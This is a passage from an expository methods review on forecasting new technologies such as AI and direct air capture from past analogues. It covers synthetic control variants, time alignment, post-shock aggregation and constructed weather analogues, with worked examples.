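| Method | Donor weights | Baseline in the early years | Estimated effect | Standard error |
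|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Equal | All years equally | −27.3 | 17.7 |
| Synthetic control | Fitted | None | −19.6 | 9.9 |
| Synthetic control with a constant gap | Fitted | All years equally | −11.1 | 9.5 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | Fitted, more spread out | Weighted years | −15.6 | 8.4 |

These are averages over 1989–2000, so they don't conflict with the original study's figure of 26 packs, which was for 2000 alone. Arkhangelsky and colleagues regard −27.3 as an overestimate, because cigarette sales in California and the other states were clearly not on parallel paths before the program. They argue that when their method and the standard one disagree, theirs is often more credible. Here the two differ by 4 packs, which is small compared with the standard errors, so we can't tell from California alone which is more credible.

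In an online teaching replication, *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*, almost all of the year weight falls on 1986, 1987 and 1988 (0.37, 0.21 and 0.43). The 1970s help choose the donor states but contribute almost nothing to the baseline from which the method measures the change.

To forecast with this method, one would add the blend's later rise to the target's weighted early average. This assumes a constant gap between the two, which is doubtful for new products. Suppose a product is in 20 percent of homes, its blend was in 12 percent at the same age, and the blend later reached 95 percent. Adding the 8-point gap gives 103 percent, which is impossible. The forecaster could work with odds instead. The product's odds of being in a home are 20 to 80, which is 1.83 times the blend's 12 to 88. Multiplying the blend's later odds by 1.83 gives 97 percent, which is possible but still assumes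 that the early lead persists in some form.

Engelbrektson allows a constant gap and also applies the penalty on distant donors. The gap makes more blends acceptable, and the penalty favors those made from donors that resemble the target.

### Narrowing the donor pool first

A researcher can also remove unsuitable donors before calculating weights, by clustering cases with similar early paths and building the blend only from the target's group. This makes sense with hundreds of donors, such as individual people or shops. With a dozen technologies, the target's group might contain two or three, and a different clustering method could easily change which ones.

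Caliper matching discards every donor beyond a maximum distance from the target, called the caliper. Caliper synthetic matching then fits a small local blend to the donors that remain. For the technology with the 16 percent price fall, the distances are about 13 for Donor A, 31 for Donor B and 40 for Donor C. A caliper of 35 keeps A and B and gives a forecast of 45 percent, while a caliper of 30 keeps only A and gives a forecast of 30 percent. The penalty moves the forecast gradually between the same two figures, which helps when there is no natural cutoff. But a caliper can exclude every donor, which shows the forecaster that none is similar enough.

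### What a new technology could supply

The variants differ a good deal in the data they need.

| Variant | Early outcomes for the target | Donors | Shared calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | Useful, but attributes can do much of the work | At least a few close to the target | Not essential |
| Average of blend and nearest match | Enough years for repeated test forecasts | At least one close to the target | Not essential |
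| Augmented | A long record or well-chosen attributes | Enough to fit a regression | Helpful, so that common shocks cancel |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | Enough years to show parallel paths | Preferably many | Important |
| Clustering or caliper | Enough to measure similarity, unless attributes do so | Many for clustering, fewer for a caliper | Not essential |

*Synthetic Difference In Differences Estimation* (Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues, 2023) describes software for the last method tested on California. The method requires repeated observations of the target and the donors over time, which technologies could provide in event time. But it also relies on shocks that hit every case in the same year, and donors lined up in event time do not share those shocks. The year weights might still be useful, since the old technologies' full records could show whether the fourth year predicts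 later adoption better than the first.

AI's short record is a bigger obstacle. The Kansas study had 89 quarters of data before the tax cut. With four yearly figures for AI, rolling test forecasts would give at most three results, and fewer if the first forecast needed more than one year of data. One bad year could then determine how much weight the nearest match gets.

A forecaster could get more data by splitting up the donors, for example by replacing the single record for electricity with separate records for the United States, Britain and Japan. The economist Bottmer points out that finer data can make estimates more precise, but also adds to the risk of overfitting when there are many donors and few early periods. The three national records are also not three independent technologies, and they add nothing to AI's own four-year record.

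The penalized version is the most practical choice for a new technology because it can match on attributes, does not need a shared calendar, and lets the forecaster set the penalty using old technologies whose outcomes are known. But it helps only if some donors are reasonably close to AI. If AI is spreading or improving faster than every donor, the forecaster would need the augmented version, which relies on a regression, and a dozen old technologies are very few to fit it on.

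## Can the method forecast a case whose future has not happened yet?

Synthetic control can also predict the future of a target that has not experienced any unusual event. *Differentially Private Synthetic Control* (Rho, Cummings and Misra, 2023) uses it this way and cites earlier work that predicted weekly sales at Walmart stores and scores in cricket matches. In a real forecast, however, donors measured over the same dates as the target have no future data yet either.

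In cricket, a forecaster can predict the rest of an innings by comparing it with finished innings at the same stage, measured by the number of balls bowled. A blend of past technologies also relies on comparing cases at the same stage, but technologies have no measure of stage as good as balls bowled.

### Lining up cases from different decades

In the factor model described earlier, the shared trend δₜ drops out of the comparison if the target and the donors live through the same years, because the weights sum to one. In event time it does not. Suppose the target's clock starts in calendar year a and donor j's clock starts in year bⱼ. In year s of the clock, the gap between the target and the blend includes

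δ(a + s) − Σ wⱼδ(bⱼ + s)

Having many donors would average out some of the peculiarities of their years, but two or three donors would not.

A close early match is also weaker evidence in event time. West Germany and its blend both went through the oil shock of 1974, but two technologies from different decades have not been through the same shocks. If a donor's early record includes a recession and the target's does not, a good match could hide a real difference between them, and a poor match could exaggerate one.

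The blend works only if the outcome depends much more on a technology's age than on the calendar date. That is plausible for falling production costs and for the slowdown in growth as a market fills up, but less so for anything that depends on interest rates, wars or how fast news of a product travels.

The forecaster must also decide where each technology's timeline starts. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* describes a formative phase in which a technology grows slowly and erratically, with little resemblance to its later growth. For successful technologies, this phase ends in "take-off", the start of consistent acceleration. Take-off is a natural starting point because it leaves out the erratic years, but most earlier studies located it with an unvalidated threshold, such as a certain market share.

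An invented example shows how much this can matter. The table gives the share of homes that have each product.

| Year since launch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 27% | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| Product X | 2% | 4% | 8% | | | | | | |
| Product Y | 1% | 4% | 15% | | | | | | |

If we count years from launch for both Product X and the donor, the forecast for Product X in its eighth year is the donor's eighth-year figure, 60 percent. If we instead count from the first year each had a share of at least 2 percent, Product X is a year ahead of the donor, so the forecast is the donor's ninth-year figure, 75 percent.

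The second clock makes the early records match exactly, but that isn't enough reason to choose it, because the match can have another explanation. While sales double every year, a product that is one year ahead of the donor has the same sales as a product at the donor's stage with a market twice as large. The first would end up about as big as the donor and the second twice as big, but nobody can tell which is the case until growth starts to slow. A share of homes can't exceed 100 percent, but many measures of AI, such as revenue or computing power, have no obvious ceiling.

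### Cases that move at different speeds

Product Y is moving twice as fast as the donor, so shifting the clock does not help. It reached 1, 4 and 15 percent in its first three years, and the donor reached those figures in years 1, 3 and 5. At that speed, Product Y's fifth year corresponds to the donor's ninth, which gives a forecast of 75 percent. Matching the two by years since launch would give 15 percent, which Product Y already reached in its third year.

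Cao and Chadefaux (2024), in *Dynamic Synthetic Controls*, stretch and compress the donors' records to account for differences in speed. They designed the method for ordinary policy studies, in which all cases share a calendar but some react to events more slowly, perhaps because their laws delay economic decisions. They use dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. It pairs the points of one series with the points of another, keeping both in order, so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible.

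They can't simply warp each donor to fit the target's whole record, because that would remove part of the effect they want to measure. If a new tax slows down a state's economy, slowing down the donors to match would hide the damage. Dynamic synthetic control therefore takes the speeds from the years before the event:

1. Pair the donor's early record with the target's, and note where the donor runs faster or slower.
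2. Take a short stretch of the donor's later record and find the stretch of its own early record that looks most similar. Assume that the same difference in speed applies, and repeat this to the end of the record.
3. Stretch or compress the donor's record accordingly, then calculate the usual weights with the adjusted donors.

Cao and Chadefaux tested this method on 100 simulated datasets, each with one target and nine donors that moved at different speeds. It beat the standard method in 77 percent of them and typically cut the squared error by about 75 percent. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had built the differing speeds into the data. More convincingly, it also beat the standard method on real data from the Basque, California and German studies when they treated the unaffected regions, states and countries as targets. For California itself, it estimated the tobacco program's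 effect in 2000 at about 31 packs per person, compared with 26 in the original study.

The procedure suits economies better than new technologies. Economies go through repeated ups and downs, so a downturn in the later record usually resembles one in the early record. A technology's later record shows rapid growth and then saturation, and its first few years resemble neither. When a donor's later record has no early match, the procedure gives it the speeds of the early stretch that looks closest, according to the documentation of one software version, mlsynth's *DTWSC*.

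Warping also makes a good match too easy to get. A curve that only rises passes through each level once, so stretching time can make any such curve fit any other over the range that both cover. A close match after warping is therefore not evidence that the two technologies are alike.

A forecaster could allow only one constant ratio of speeds, as in the example of Product Y. This is harder to abuse, but when the record is short, a small change in the data can still shift the forecast a lot. If Product Y had reached 11 percent in its third year instead of 15, it would be moving about 1.7 times as fast as the donor, and the forecast for its fifth year would drop from 75 percent to about 58.

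Old records may also come at different intervals from new ones, such as a census every ten years for one technology and a monthly survey for another. Bellot and van der Schaar (2021), in *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time*, treat each record as occasional readings from a continuous path. A neural network learns how changes in the donors translate into changes in the target, so the relationship can vary instead of staying fixed as it does with ordinary weights. In their simulations, this lowered the average error from 0.052 to 0.048 with complete data, and from 0.055 to 0.049 with 70 percent of the observations deleted. The gains are modest, and the approach still needs many observations of the target before the forecast begins.

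### Adding old shocks to a new baseline

Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, avoid much of the alignment problem by borrowing less from each donor. They consider a series that has just suffered a shock whose effect nobody has measured yet. For example, an investor might want to predict tomorrow's share price for a company that received terrible news after the stock market closed. The donors are finished episodes with a similar shock.

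For each donor, they fit a model that predicts each value from the previous one and from other relevant variables, with an extra term for the day of the shock. The size of that term, αⱼ, is the estimated effect of the shock on donor j. They then fit a separate model to the target, using only data from before its own shock, and add a weighted average of the donors' effects:

forecast = target's baseline + Σ wⱼαⱼ

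A forecaster can weight the effects equally, give more weight to those estimated most precisely, or choose weights by matching attributes, as in synthetic control.

This blend averages the effects of the donors' shocks, whereas an ordinary one averages their outcomes. Each donor's model already accounts for the level of its series before the shock, so it matters much less that one episode took place in 2008 and another in 2014. The donors also don't need to move with the target in normal times, and Lin and Eck assume they are independent of it. But the target's shock and the donors' shocks must come from the same family of probability distributions.

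Lin and Eck also work out when the adjustment helps. Let μ be the expected size of the target's shock, and let V be the variance of the estimate made from the donors. Ignoring the shock adds μ² to the expected squared error. Adjusting for it adds V instead, provided the estimate is right on average. The adjustment therefore lowers the expected error when

V < μ²

If the estimate is biased, we must add the squared bias to V. In either case, the part of the shock unique to the target remains, because no donor contains information about it.

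Adjusting the forecast therefore helps when shocks of this kind are large and fairly consistent. In simulations with an average shock of about 52, adjusting clearly helped when the random part of the shocks had a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 25, but not reliably when it was 50 or 100. Lin and Eck found no evidence that using 25 donors instead of 5 made the forecasts more accurate, although larger pools made it easier to judge in advance whether to adjust.

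### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

The real-world example is the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips. Over the weekend of March 7–8, 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war, and several American states declared emergencies over the coronavirus. The task is to predict Monday's price from data up to Friday. The donors are five earlier shocks to the same company's shares, four from the 2008 financial crisis and one from November 2014, when OPEC caused a supply shock.

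In *postshock*, Wang and Eck (2026) repeat the example with a software package they wrote for this kind of forecast. They match the episodes on five measures taken just before each shock: the S&P 500 stock index, the oil price, the value of the dollar, the Treasury bill rate and an index of expected stock market volatility. Only two donors get any weight, 0.637 for November 28, 2014 and 0.363 for September 29, 2008.

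| | Price on March 9, 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without adjustment | $44.73 | $10.66 |
| Baseline plus equal-weighted shocks | $39.75 | $5.68 |
| Baseline plus shocks weighted by similarity | $39.11 | $5.04 |
| Actual price | $34.07 | |

The similarity weights imply a shock of −$5.62, which cuts the error by about half.

In Lin and Eck's original figures, the condition for adjusting held by a wide margin. They estimated the five shocks at −$0.92, −$7.06, −$5.78, −$6.40 and −$4.21, averaging −$4.87. The square of that average is 23.7, while their estimate of V was 0.42. That estimate treats the five episodes as fixed. Allowing for the spread among them raises V to about 1.2, which is still far below 23.7.

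The forecast was still more than $5 too high, because this was by far the largest shock the company's shares had ever had. The original baseline missed by $9.87. No weighted average of the donors' shocks could be lower than −$7.06, so even the best possible weights would have left an error of about $2.80. This is the convex hull problem again, this time in the outcome, and matching the attributes more closely would not have solved it.

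It is also unclear whether the similarity weights improved the forecast. In the original study, the simple average did slightly better than the weighted one, with an error of $5.32 against $5.39. The two studies differ in several details, including the day whose market figures they use for matching. One share price on one day is also too little evidence to tell which kind of weighting is better.

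Both papers come much closer to the actual price by assuming that two shocks hit at once. They put the 2014 episode in a "supply" pool and the 2008 episodes in a "demand" pool, estimate an effect from each, and add both effects. In the package's version, this gives $33.18, an error of $0.89. Multiplying both effects by 0.9 gives $34.33, an error of $0.26. Adding effects can take a forecast beyond the most extreme donor. But the 0.9 is arbitrary, and Wang and Eck caution that the data do not identify separate supply and demand effects. Both papers also evaluated the split on a day whose outcome was already known, so the small errors are weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do with it beforehand.

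In another of Wang and Eck's examples, the forecast depended heavily on the choice of donors. They forecast the volatility of a fund of American financial companies on the day after the 2016 presidential election. The observed figure was 1.75. The weighted forecast was 0.23 with three earlier American elections as donors, 0.78 with those elections and three episodes from the Brexit referendum campaign, and 1.52 with one election and two Brexit episodes. In hindsight, the Brexit vote was a better guide to a surprising election than most earlier elections, but a forecaster would have needed to expect a surprise to choose the donors that way.

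This approach could suit forecasts of productivity or employment better than forecasts of AI adoption. Adoption has no baseline from before AI existed, but productivity and employment have long records, so a forecaster could project how they would develop without AI and then add the effects that electricity or computers had on the same measures. The existing software would need changes because it adds the same amount to every future period. That may be adequate for a share price on the next day, but the effects of electricity built up over decades. The forecaster would also need a credible estimate of electricity's effect on productivity, which is much harder to get than an estimate of a bank failure's effect on a share price.

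### Direct air capture

The closest precedent for forecasting a new technology from old ones comes from climate research. Direct air capture plants remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air. About 27 small plants exist, and in 2024 they captured roughly 10,000 tonnes. Many companies aim to capture a billion tonnes a year by 2050, 100,000 times as much. The technology has too little history to extrapolate from, so researchers have turned to older technologies as analogues.

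In *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, Edwards, Thomas and colleagues (2024) combined the growth of past technologies with early signs of adoption and projected a separate path for each past technology. Direct air capture could remove up to 4.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by mid-century if it grows like solar panels, but as little as 0.2 billion if it grows like natural gas pipelines.

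They fed these paths into a model of the world's energy system, with warming limited to 1.5 °C by the end of the century. With the slower analogues, the simulated energy system had to cut emissions elsewhere, and in 2050 it generated 44 percent less power from fossil fuels without carbon capture than with the faster ones. The choice of analogue therefore affects how many power stations would have to close early.

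The top of the range depends on whether solar panels belong among the donors. In a differently worded abstract on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's website, Edwards and colleagues describe solar as a less similar analogue that may represent an emergency effort. They also name wind power and nickel mining as faster-growing analogues, and railroads and gas pipelines as slower ones.

In *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026) chose ammonia as their middle case because one design of direct air capture, which uses a liquid solvent at high temperature, resembles an ammonia plant. Another design uses solid materials at lower temperatures, and they consider the comparison with ammonia unjustified there. They added wind power because these units, like wind turbines, lend themselves to mass production. Liquefied natural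 gas is the slow case, following earlier research that called it a conservative analogue. They also wanted analogues with very different growth rates, so part of the width of their range comes from how they selected the analogues.

In the model, growth follows an S-shaped curve. Each of the 1,000 runs per scenario draws three numbers at random: the capacity in 2030 (8.8 million tonnes on average), the growth rate (from a range based on the analogue's history) and the eventual demand in 2050 (from zero to 5.1 billion tonnes). The table gives the median results in millions of tonnes a year. For comparison, the last column shows 8.8 million tonnes compounded for 20 years at the analogue's typical growth rate.

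| Analogue | Typical yearly growth | Median for 2050 | Median with strong policy support | Simple compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 3.8% | 20 | 180 | 19 |
| Ammonia | 11% | 70 | 600 | 71 |
| Wind power | 20% | 250 | 1,600 | 337 |

Compounding alone nearly reproduces the medians for liquefied natural gas and ammonia but overshoots the median for wind, presumably because the model slows growth as capacity approaches demand. The range is therefore wide mainly because even small differences in growth rates multiply over 20 years. Wind's percentage growth rate was about five times that of liquefied natural gas, and their medians differ by a factor of more than twelve.

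The starting point also matters. Capacity would have to grow about 27 percent a year to get from 8.8 million tonnes in 2030 to a billion by 2050, but only 13 percent a year if it started ten times higher. This is why a tenfold increase in capacity by 2030 had the largest effect of any policy in the model. On its own, it raised the median for ammonia to about 500 million tonnes, while policies that made future demand larger or more certain raised it by 5 percent or less.

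The two studies' forecasts differ considerably, even though they cover the same technology at about the same date. The lowest figure from Edwards and colleagues, 0.2 billion tonnes, is close to the median that Zurbriggen and colleagues get from their fastest analogue. The teams used different analogues, models and information about the early years. Neither averaged its analogues into a single path. Databases of past adoption such as HATCH offer many more candidate analogues, so either team could easily widen its range.

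Researchers also have to decide which feature of an analogue to carry over. Zurbriggen and colleagues use percentage growth, which ignores the size of the market. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* instead compares how much capacity each technology added per year at its peak, as a share of its market. For nuclear, wind and solar power, the market is the total electricity supply. For carbon capture equipment, which captures carbon dioxide mostly at power stations and factories, it is mainly the emissions from industries that could use the equipment. This makes power stations and tonnes of carbon dioxide comparable, but the forecaster also has to predict the size of the new market.

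All these growth rates come from technologies that had already taken off. Zurbriggen and colleagues assume that direct air capture will reach that stage by 2030, but they warn that young technologies may not follow an S-curve at first. If direct air capture reached 8.8 million tonnes in 2035 rather than 2030, compounding at ammonia's growth rate would give about 42 million tonnes in 2050 instead of 71 million, and compounding at wind's rate would give about 136 million instead of 337 million. The delay lowers the forecast most when the analogue grows fastest, so the starting date matters most to a forecaster who expects rapid growth.

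## What have weather and climate forecasters learned from using past states as analogues?

In the simplest form of analogue forecasting, a forecaster searches the records for the weather map most like today's and predicts whatever followed it. Weather forecasters usually learn within days or months whether a forecast was right. McDermott and Wikle (2015), in *A Model-Based Approach for Analog Spatio-Temporal Dynamic Forecasting*, trace the method to the 1920s and mention a disputed story that one of its champions used it to forecast the weather for the D-Day landings. It fell out of favor once computers could solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, but later returned for forecasts more than about ten days ahead, where those equations lose their advantage.

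### The search for a close match

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used analogues to study how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. If two past states were nearly identical, the speed at which they drifted apart would show how quickly a small measurement error spoils a forecast. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* describes how he used data for 1963–1967 at three levels of the atmosphere to compare states from different years that fell within a month of each other in the calendar. Among more than 400,000 pairs, he found no truly good match. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair.

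The smallest differences between paired past states grew by nearly 10 percent a day, which would double them in just over a week. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012), Lorenz expected very close pairs to separate faster than these mediocre matches.

A record much longer than five years would not have solved the problem. In 1994 Huug van den Dool, of the U.S. Climate Prediction Center, estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two flow patterns over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere that differed by no more than the measurement error of the time. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. The climate.gov article *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* also cites the 10³⁰ figure. Van den Dool thought that with 10 to 100 years of data, forecasters could hope for a natural match only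 over a small area or on two or three features.

The number is so large because the chances of matching each independent feature multiply together. If one past state in ten is close enough on any single feature, one in a thousand is close enough on three features, and one in 10²⁰ on twenty.

Cecconi and colleagues measured this in a simplified model of the atmosphere, which they ran with 20 variables and with 21. Both versions are chaotic, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. Yet close matches were much easier to find with 21 variables, because in that version the variables happen to move together more. It behaves as if it had only about 3.1 independent dimensions, compared with 6.6 for the version with 20. The chance that a past state lies within a distance ε of the present one is roughly proportional to

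ε^D

where D is the effective number of dimensions. To get a match twice as close, a forecaster therefore needs about 9 times as much history when D is 3.1, and about 97 times as much when D is 6.6. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the number of dimensions limits this kind of forecasting more than chaos does. They give the tides as a practical case where it works.

Forecasts of El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, have the same problem on a smaller scale. The climate.gov article describes a forecast based on six past cases that later developed very differently from one another. It explains that the record has too few close matches and that any rule for picking cases ignores some relevant information. A more sophisticated rule would barely have narrowed the range of outcomes.

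### Building an analogue out of many years

Because no past state closely matches the present one, van den Dool proposed using a constructed analogue, a weighted sum of many past states that reproduces the present state. The forecaster then applies the same weights to what followed each of those past states.

The data are departures from normal for the time of year. Let T(s) be this year's figure at place s, and Xⱼ(s) the figure for past year j. The forecaster chooses weights aⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

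Σₛ [T(s) − Σⱼ aⱼXⱼ(s)]²

The solution satisfies one equation for each past year i:

Σⱼ aⱼ(Xᵢ·Xⱼ) = Xᵢ·T

The dot means multiplying two years' figures at each place and adding the results. If Yⱼ is what followed year j, the forecast is Σⱼ aⱼYⱼ.

Here is an invented example with two regions and two past years, in millimeters above or below normal.

| | Northern soil moisture, April | Southern soil moisture, April | Rainfall the next summer |
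|---|---|---|---|
| Year A | +20 | +10 | +30 |
| Year B | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| This year | +16 | −2 | unknown |
| Constructed analogue (0.6 of A, −0.4 of B) | +16 | −2 | +10 |
| Best blend with synthetic control's limits (A alone) | +20 | +10 | +30 |

A·A and B·B are both 500, and A·B is zero. A·T is 300 and B·T is −200, so the weights are 300/500 = 0.6 and −200/500 = −0.4. Year B had a dry north and a wet south, so subtracting part of it makes the blend wetter in the north and drier in the south, as required to match this year. Synthetic control does not allow negative weights, so it would have to use Year A alone, and its rainfall forecast would be three times as high.

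Negative weights let a forecaster use every past year twice, once as it was and once with its departures from average reversed. But a forecaster who uses them has to assume that opposite conditions have opposite effects. For example, if a warm Pacific brings 20 millimeters of extra rain, an equally cold one must bring 20 millimeters less than normal. McDermott and Wikle note that rainfall over North America does not respond linearly to Pacific temperatures.

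Van den Dool, Huang and Fan (2003), in *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method*, applied the method to soil moisture in 102 areas of the United States. They reproduced the soil moisture map for the end of April 2000 as a weighted blend of 66 past years, with weights ranging from −0.19 for 1965 to 0.17 for 1954. The blend matched a smoothed version of the map to within a few millimeters. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.90, whereas those in synthetic control always add up to 1. To keep the forecasts from swinging too widely, Van den Dool and colleagues used the same kind of ridge penalty as augmented synthetic control.

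They also invented a map with one wet patch in Texas and Oklahoma and normal soil moisture everywhere else. They say this pattern has never occurred and never will, but they found weights that reproduced it fairly well. They used those weights to forecast extra rain to the northeast, though nobody can check that forecast. So when weights can be negative, a close match doesn't show that anything similar has ever happened.

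### What the weights predicted

Van den Dool and colleagues tested the method on 252 starting months from 1981 to 2001. When they forecast a past year, they left that year out of the calculation. The correlation between forecast and actual soil moisture was about 0.6 one month ahead. For evaporation it was also about 0.6 in summer but only 0.2 to 0.3 in the cold half of the year. For temperature it was typically 0.2 to 0.3, and for rainfall barely 0.1.

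Although all of these forecasts used the same weights, matching the starting point well did not make every outcome predictable. Soil moisture probably scored high in large part because soil dries slowly, with wet or dry spells lasting about four months. A blend that matches AI's early adoption might likewise predict later adoption fairly well but employment hardly at all.

As with West Germany's donors, the weights are a poor guide to which past cases resemble the present one. *Constructed Analogue (CA) Prediction of the Tropical Pacific SST* (van den Dool, 2003) lists each past year's similarity to 2003 next to its weight in a forecast of Pacific temperatures. The most similar year, 1990, got a weight of 0.10, while 2001 got 0.27. The year 1983 was slightly similar but got −0.10. The calculation sets all the weights together, so a year's weight depends on what the other years contribute.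 The method had done very well on the cold spell of 1998–2001 and badly, at least six months ahead, on the warm spell that began in 2002.

Tippett and DelSole (2013) showed in *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* that standard versions of the method give exactly the same forecasts as linear regression and overfit in the same way when there are many predictors. Van den Dool and colleagues had argued that the method could not overfit the link between soil moisture and, say, rainfall, because the weights are chosen without using rainfall data.

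In the invented example, a regression that predicts rainfall as 0.8 times northern soil moisture plus 1.4 times southern soil moisture fits Years A and B perfectly. For this year it gives 0.8 × 16 − 1.4 × 2 = 10, the same as the constructed analogue. But with two coefficients and two years, the regression would have fitted perfectly even if soil moisture had no effect on rain. When Tippett and DelSole added predictors to an El Niño forecast, they got erratic forecasts with little skill.

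### One analogue or many

Forecasters can also average several analogues without using negative weights. In *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, Zhao and Giannakis (2014) give each past state a positive weight, which is smaller the less that state resembles the present one. They tested this on a simple model of the atmosphere and on the North Pacific in a detailed climate model. In both, the weighted averages were significantly more accurate than the single closest analogue.

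Forecasters also matched short sequences instead of single moments. Two maps of sea surface temperature can look alike while the water below is in very different states, and the preceding months help to tell the two cases apart.

The average of the nearby analogues may still differ from the present state. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to handle the difference. Suppose 10 percent of homes have a new product. Three older products went from 7, 8 and 9 percent of homes to 10, 12 and 14 percent in two years.

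| Scheme | Calculation with equal weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Locally constant | Average of the later figures | 12% |
| Locally incremental | Today's 10% plus the average rise of 4 points | 14% |
| Locally linear | Regression of later figures on earlier ones | 16% |

The locally constant scheme works like an ordinary blend. The incremental scheme keeps a constant gap between the target and the blend, as synthetic difference-in-differences does. The linear scheme corrects the blend with a regression, as augmented synthetic control does.

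The best scheme depends on how small differences change over time. Let g be the gap between the average analogue and the present state, and suppose a gap of 1 point now becomes J points later. The locally constant forecast is then off by about J × g and the incremental one by about (J − 1) × g, while the linear one removes this error if it estimates J correctly. In the example, g is −2 and J is 2, so the constant forecast is 4 points too low and the incremental one 2 points too low. While a product is taking off, a small lead tends to grow and J is above 1, which favors the incremental scheme over the constant one. Near saturation, early leads fade and J approaches zero, so the constant scheme does better.

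The formulas of Platzer and colleagues include another error term, which is the same in all three schemes. It comes from any difference between the rules that govern the analogues and those that govern the present case, and reweighting the analogues does not remove it. Weather forecasters can usually neglect it when their analogues come from real observations, because the same physics governed the atmosphere in 1955 as it does now.

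Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, treat the outcomes that followed the best matches as a probability distribution for what comes next, instead of averaging the analogues.

### Learning which regions must match

All these methods need a definition of similarity. Matching the whole globe takes a huge library of past states, but matching only the region of interest ignores distant influences such as El Niño. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs...*, trained a neural network to work out where a match matters. The network learns a "mask", which is a map that gives every place a weight:

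1. Take two climate states, multiply both by the mask and measure how much they differ.
2. From that difference, predict how much the region of interest will differ between the two cases a month or two later.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual difference, and adjust the mask to reduce the error.
4. Repeat with many other pairs.

The forecaster then uses the finished mask to pick the closest past states and, for temperature, averages what followed them. Like the v's in synthetic control, the mask sets how much each attribute counts.

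Landsberg and colleagues used simulations because observations alone would have been too few. Their library came from 19 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100, for a total of nearly 4,800 simulated years. They trained the mask on ten more runs. Pairing each year in those ten runs with each year in the library gives about 12 million possible pairs for each calendar month.

For summer temperatures in the American Midwest a month ahead, the mask improved the main skill score over older ways of choosing analogues by 17 percent on simulated data and 51 percent on data based on real observations. The advantage was larger for forecasts of extreme temperatures. Absolute skill was still modest, as it usually is at this range. For winter winds over the North Atlantic, accuracy improved by only 6 percent on simulated data and 1 percent on observation-based data. The temperature forecasts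 worked best with 50 to 100 analogues and the wind forecasts with 400 to 800.

Surface temperatures were more useful for predicting the winds than earlier winds were. Van den Dool and colleagues had similarly found that matching past soil moisture gave better rainfall forecasts than matching past rainfall. A product's early sales may therefore not be the best thing to match when forecasting its later sales.

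A technology forecaster could also try to learn a mask, but 20 technologies make only 190 pairs, and each technology appears in 19 of them. Those pairs might be enough to compare two or three candidate attributes, but not to choose among dozens.

### From weather to technologies

Analogue forecasters work with thousands of past states of a single system under fixed physical laws. When conditions drift, they can often correct for it, as Landsberg and colleagues did by removing the long-term warming trend before looking for matches. Electricity and AI are different systems, and incomes, laws and communications changed a great deal between them. Differences between the rules governing past and present cases cause little error in weather forecasts but could be the largest source of error in a technology forecast, and there is no agreed trend to subtract.

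There are also far fewer past technologies to draw on than past weather states. Suppose 20 old technologies are spread evenly and independently over the range of each attribute, and call a donor close if it lies within a tenth of the range on either side of the new technology. The expected number of close donors is about four when matching on one attribute, 0.8 on two and 0.16 on three. More donors would be close if the attributes were related, but a long list of unrelated attributes would leave none.

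Technology adoption, however, is much simpler than weather. A few numbers, such as the starting date, the speed and the ceiling, describe most of a typical adoption curve. If a few attributes largely determine those numbers, a small library of past technologies could still be useful, just as van den Dool expected natural analogues to work for two or three features of the atmosphere.

It is harder for AI forecasters to make up for the lack of frequent checks. A daily weather forecaster gets hundreds of results a year and can drop a method that doesn't work, while someone who forecasts AI ten years ahead waits ten years for one result. Hindcasts of older technologies can provide more tests, but 20 technologies allow at most 20 separate ones, compared with the 252 starting months that van den Dool and colleagues used for soil moisture.

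## Do the attributes of technologies combine additively?

A blend can match a new technology on every attribute and still give a bad forecast if the outcome does not depend linearly on those attributes. Linearity requires that each attribute add its own amount to the outcome, whatever the other attributes are (additivity), and that this amount be proportional to the attribute. When the effects add up but follow a curve, a change of scale can often straighten the curve. Attributes that change each other's effects are harder to deal with.

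### Two sources of error

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, the journal version of their paper, show exactly where nonlinearity enters. Let f(x) be the expected outcome of a case with attributes x. The target has attributes T, donor j has attributes xⱼ and weight wⱼ, and the blend has attributes B = Σ wⱼxⱼ. The total error is f(T) − Σ wⱼf(xⱼ). Subtracting f(B) and adding it back splits the error in two:

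f(T) − Σ wⱼf(xⱼ) = [f(T) − f(B)] + [f(B) − Σ wⱼf(xⱼ)]

The first bracket is the extrapolation bias, which is zero if the blend matches the target's attributes. The second is the interpolation bias, the difference between the outcome of a real case with the blend's attributes and the average of the donors' outcomes, which is zero if f is linear. The standard method minimizes the attribute mismatch that causes the first bias but does not account for the second. Using only the nearest match involves no averaging, so it has no interpolation bias, but it usually has some extrapolation bias.

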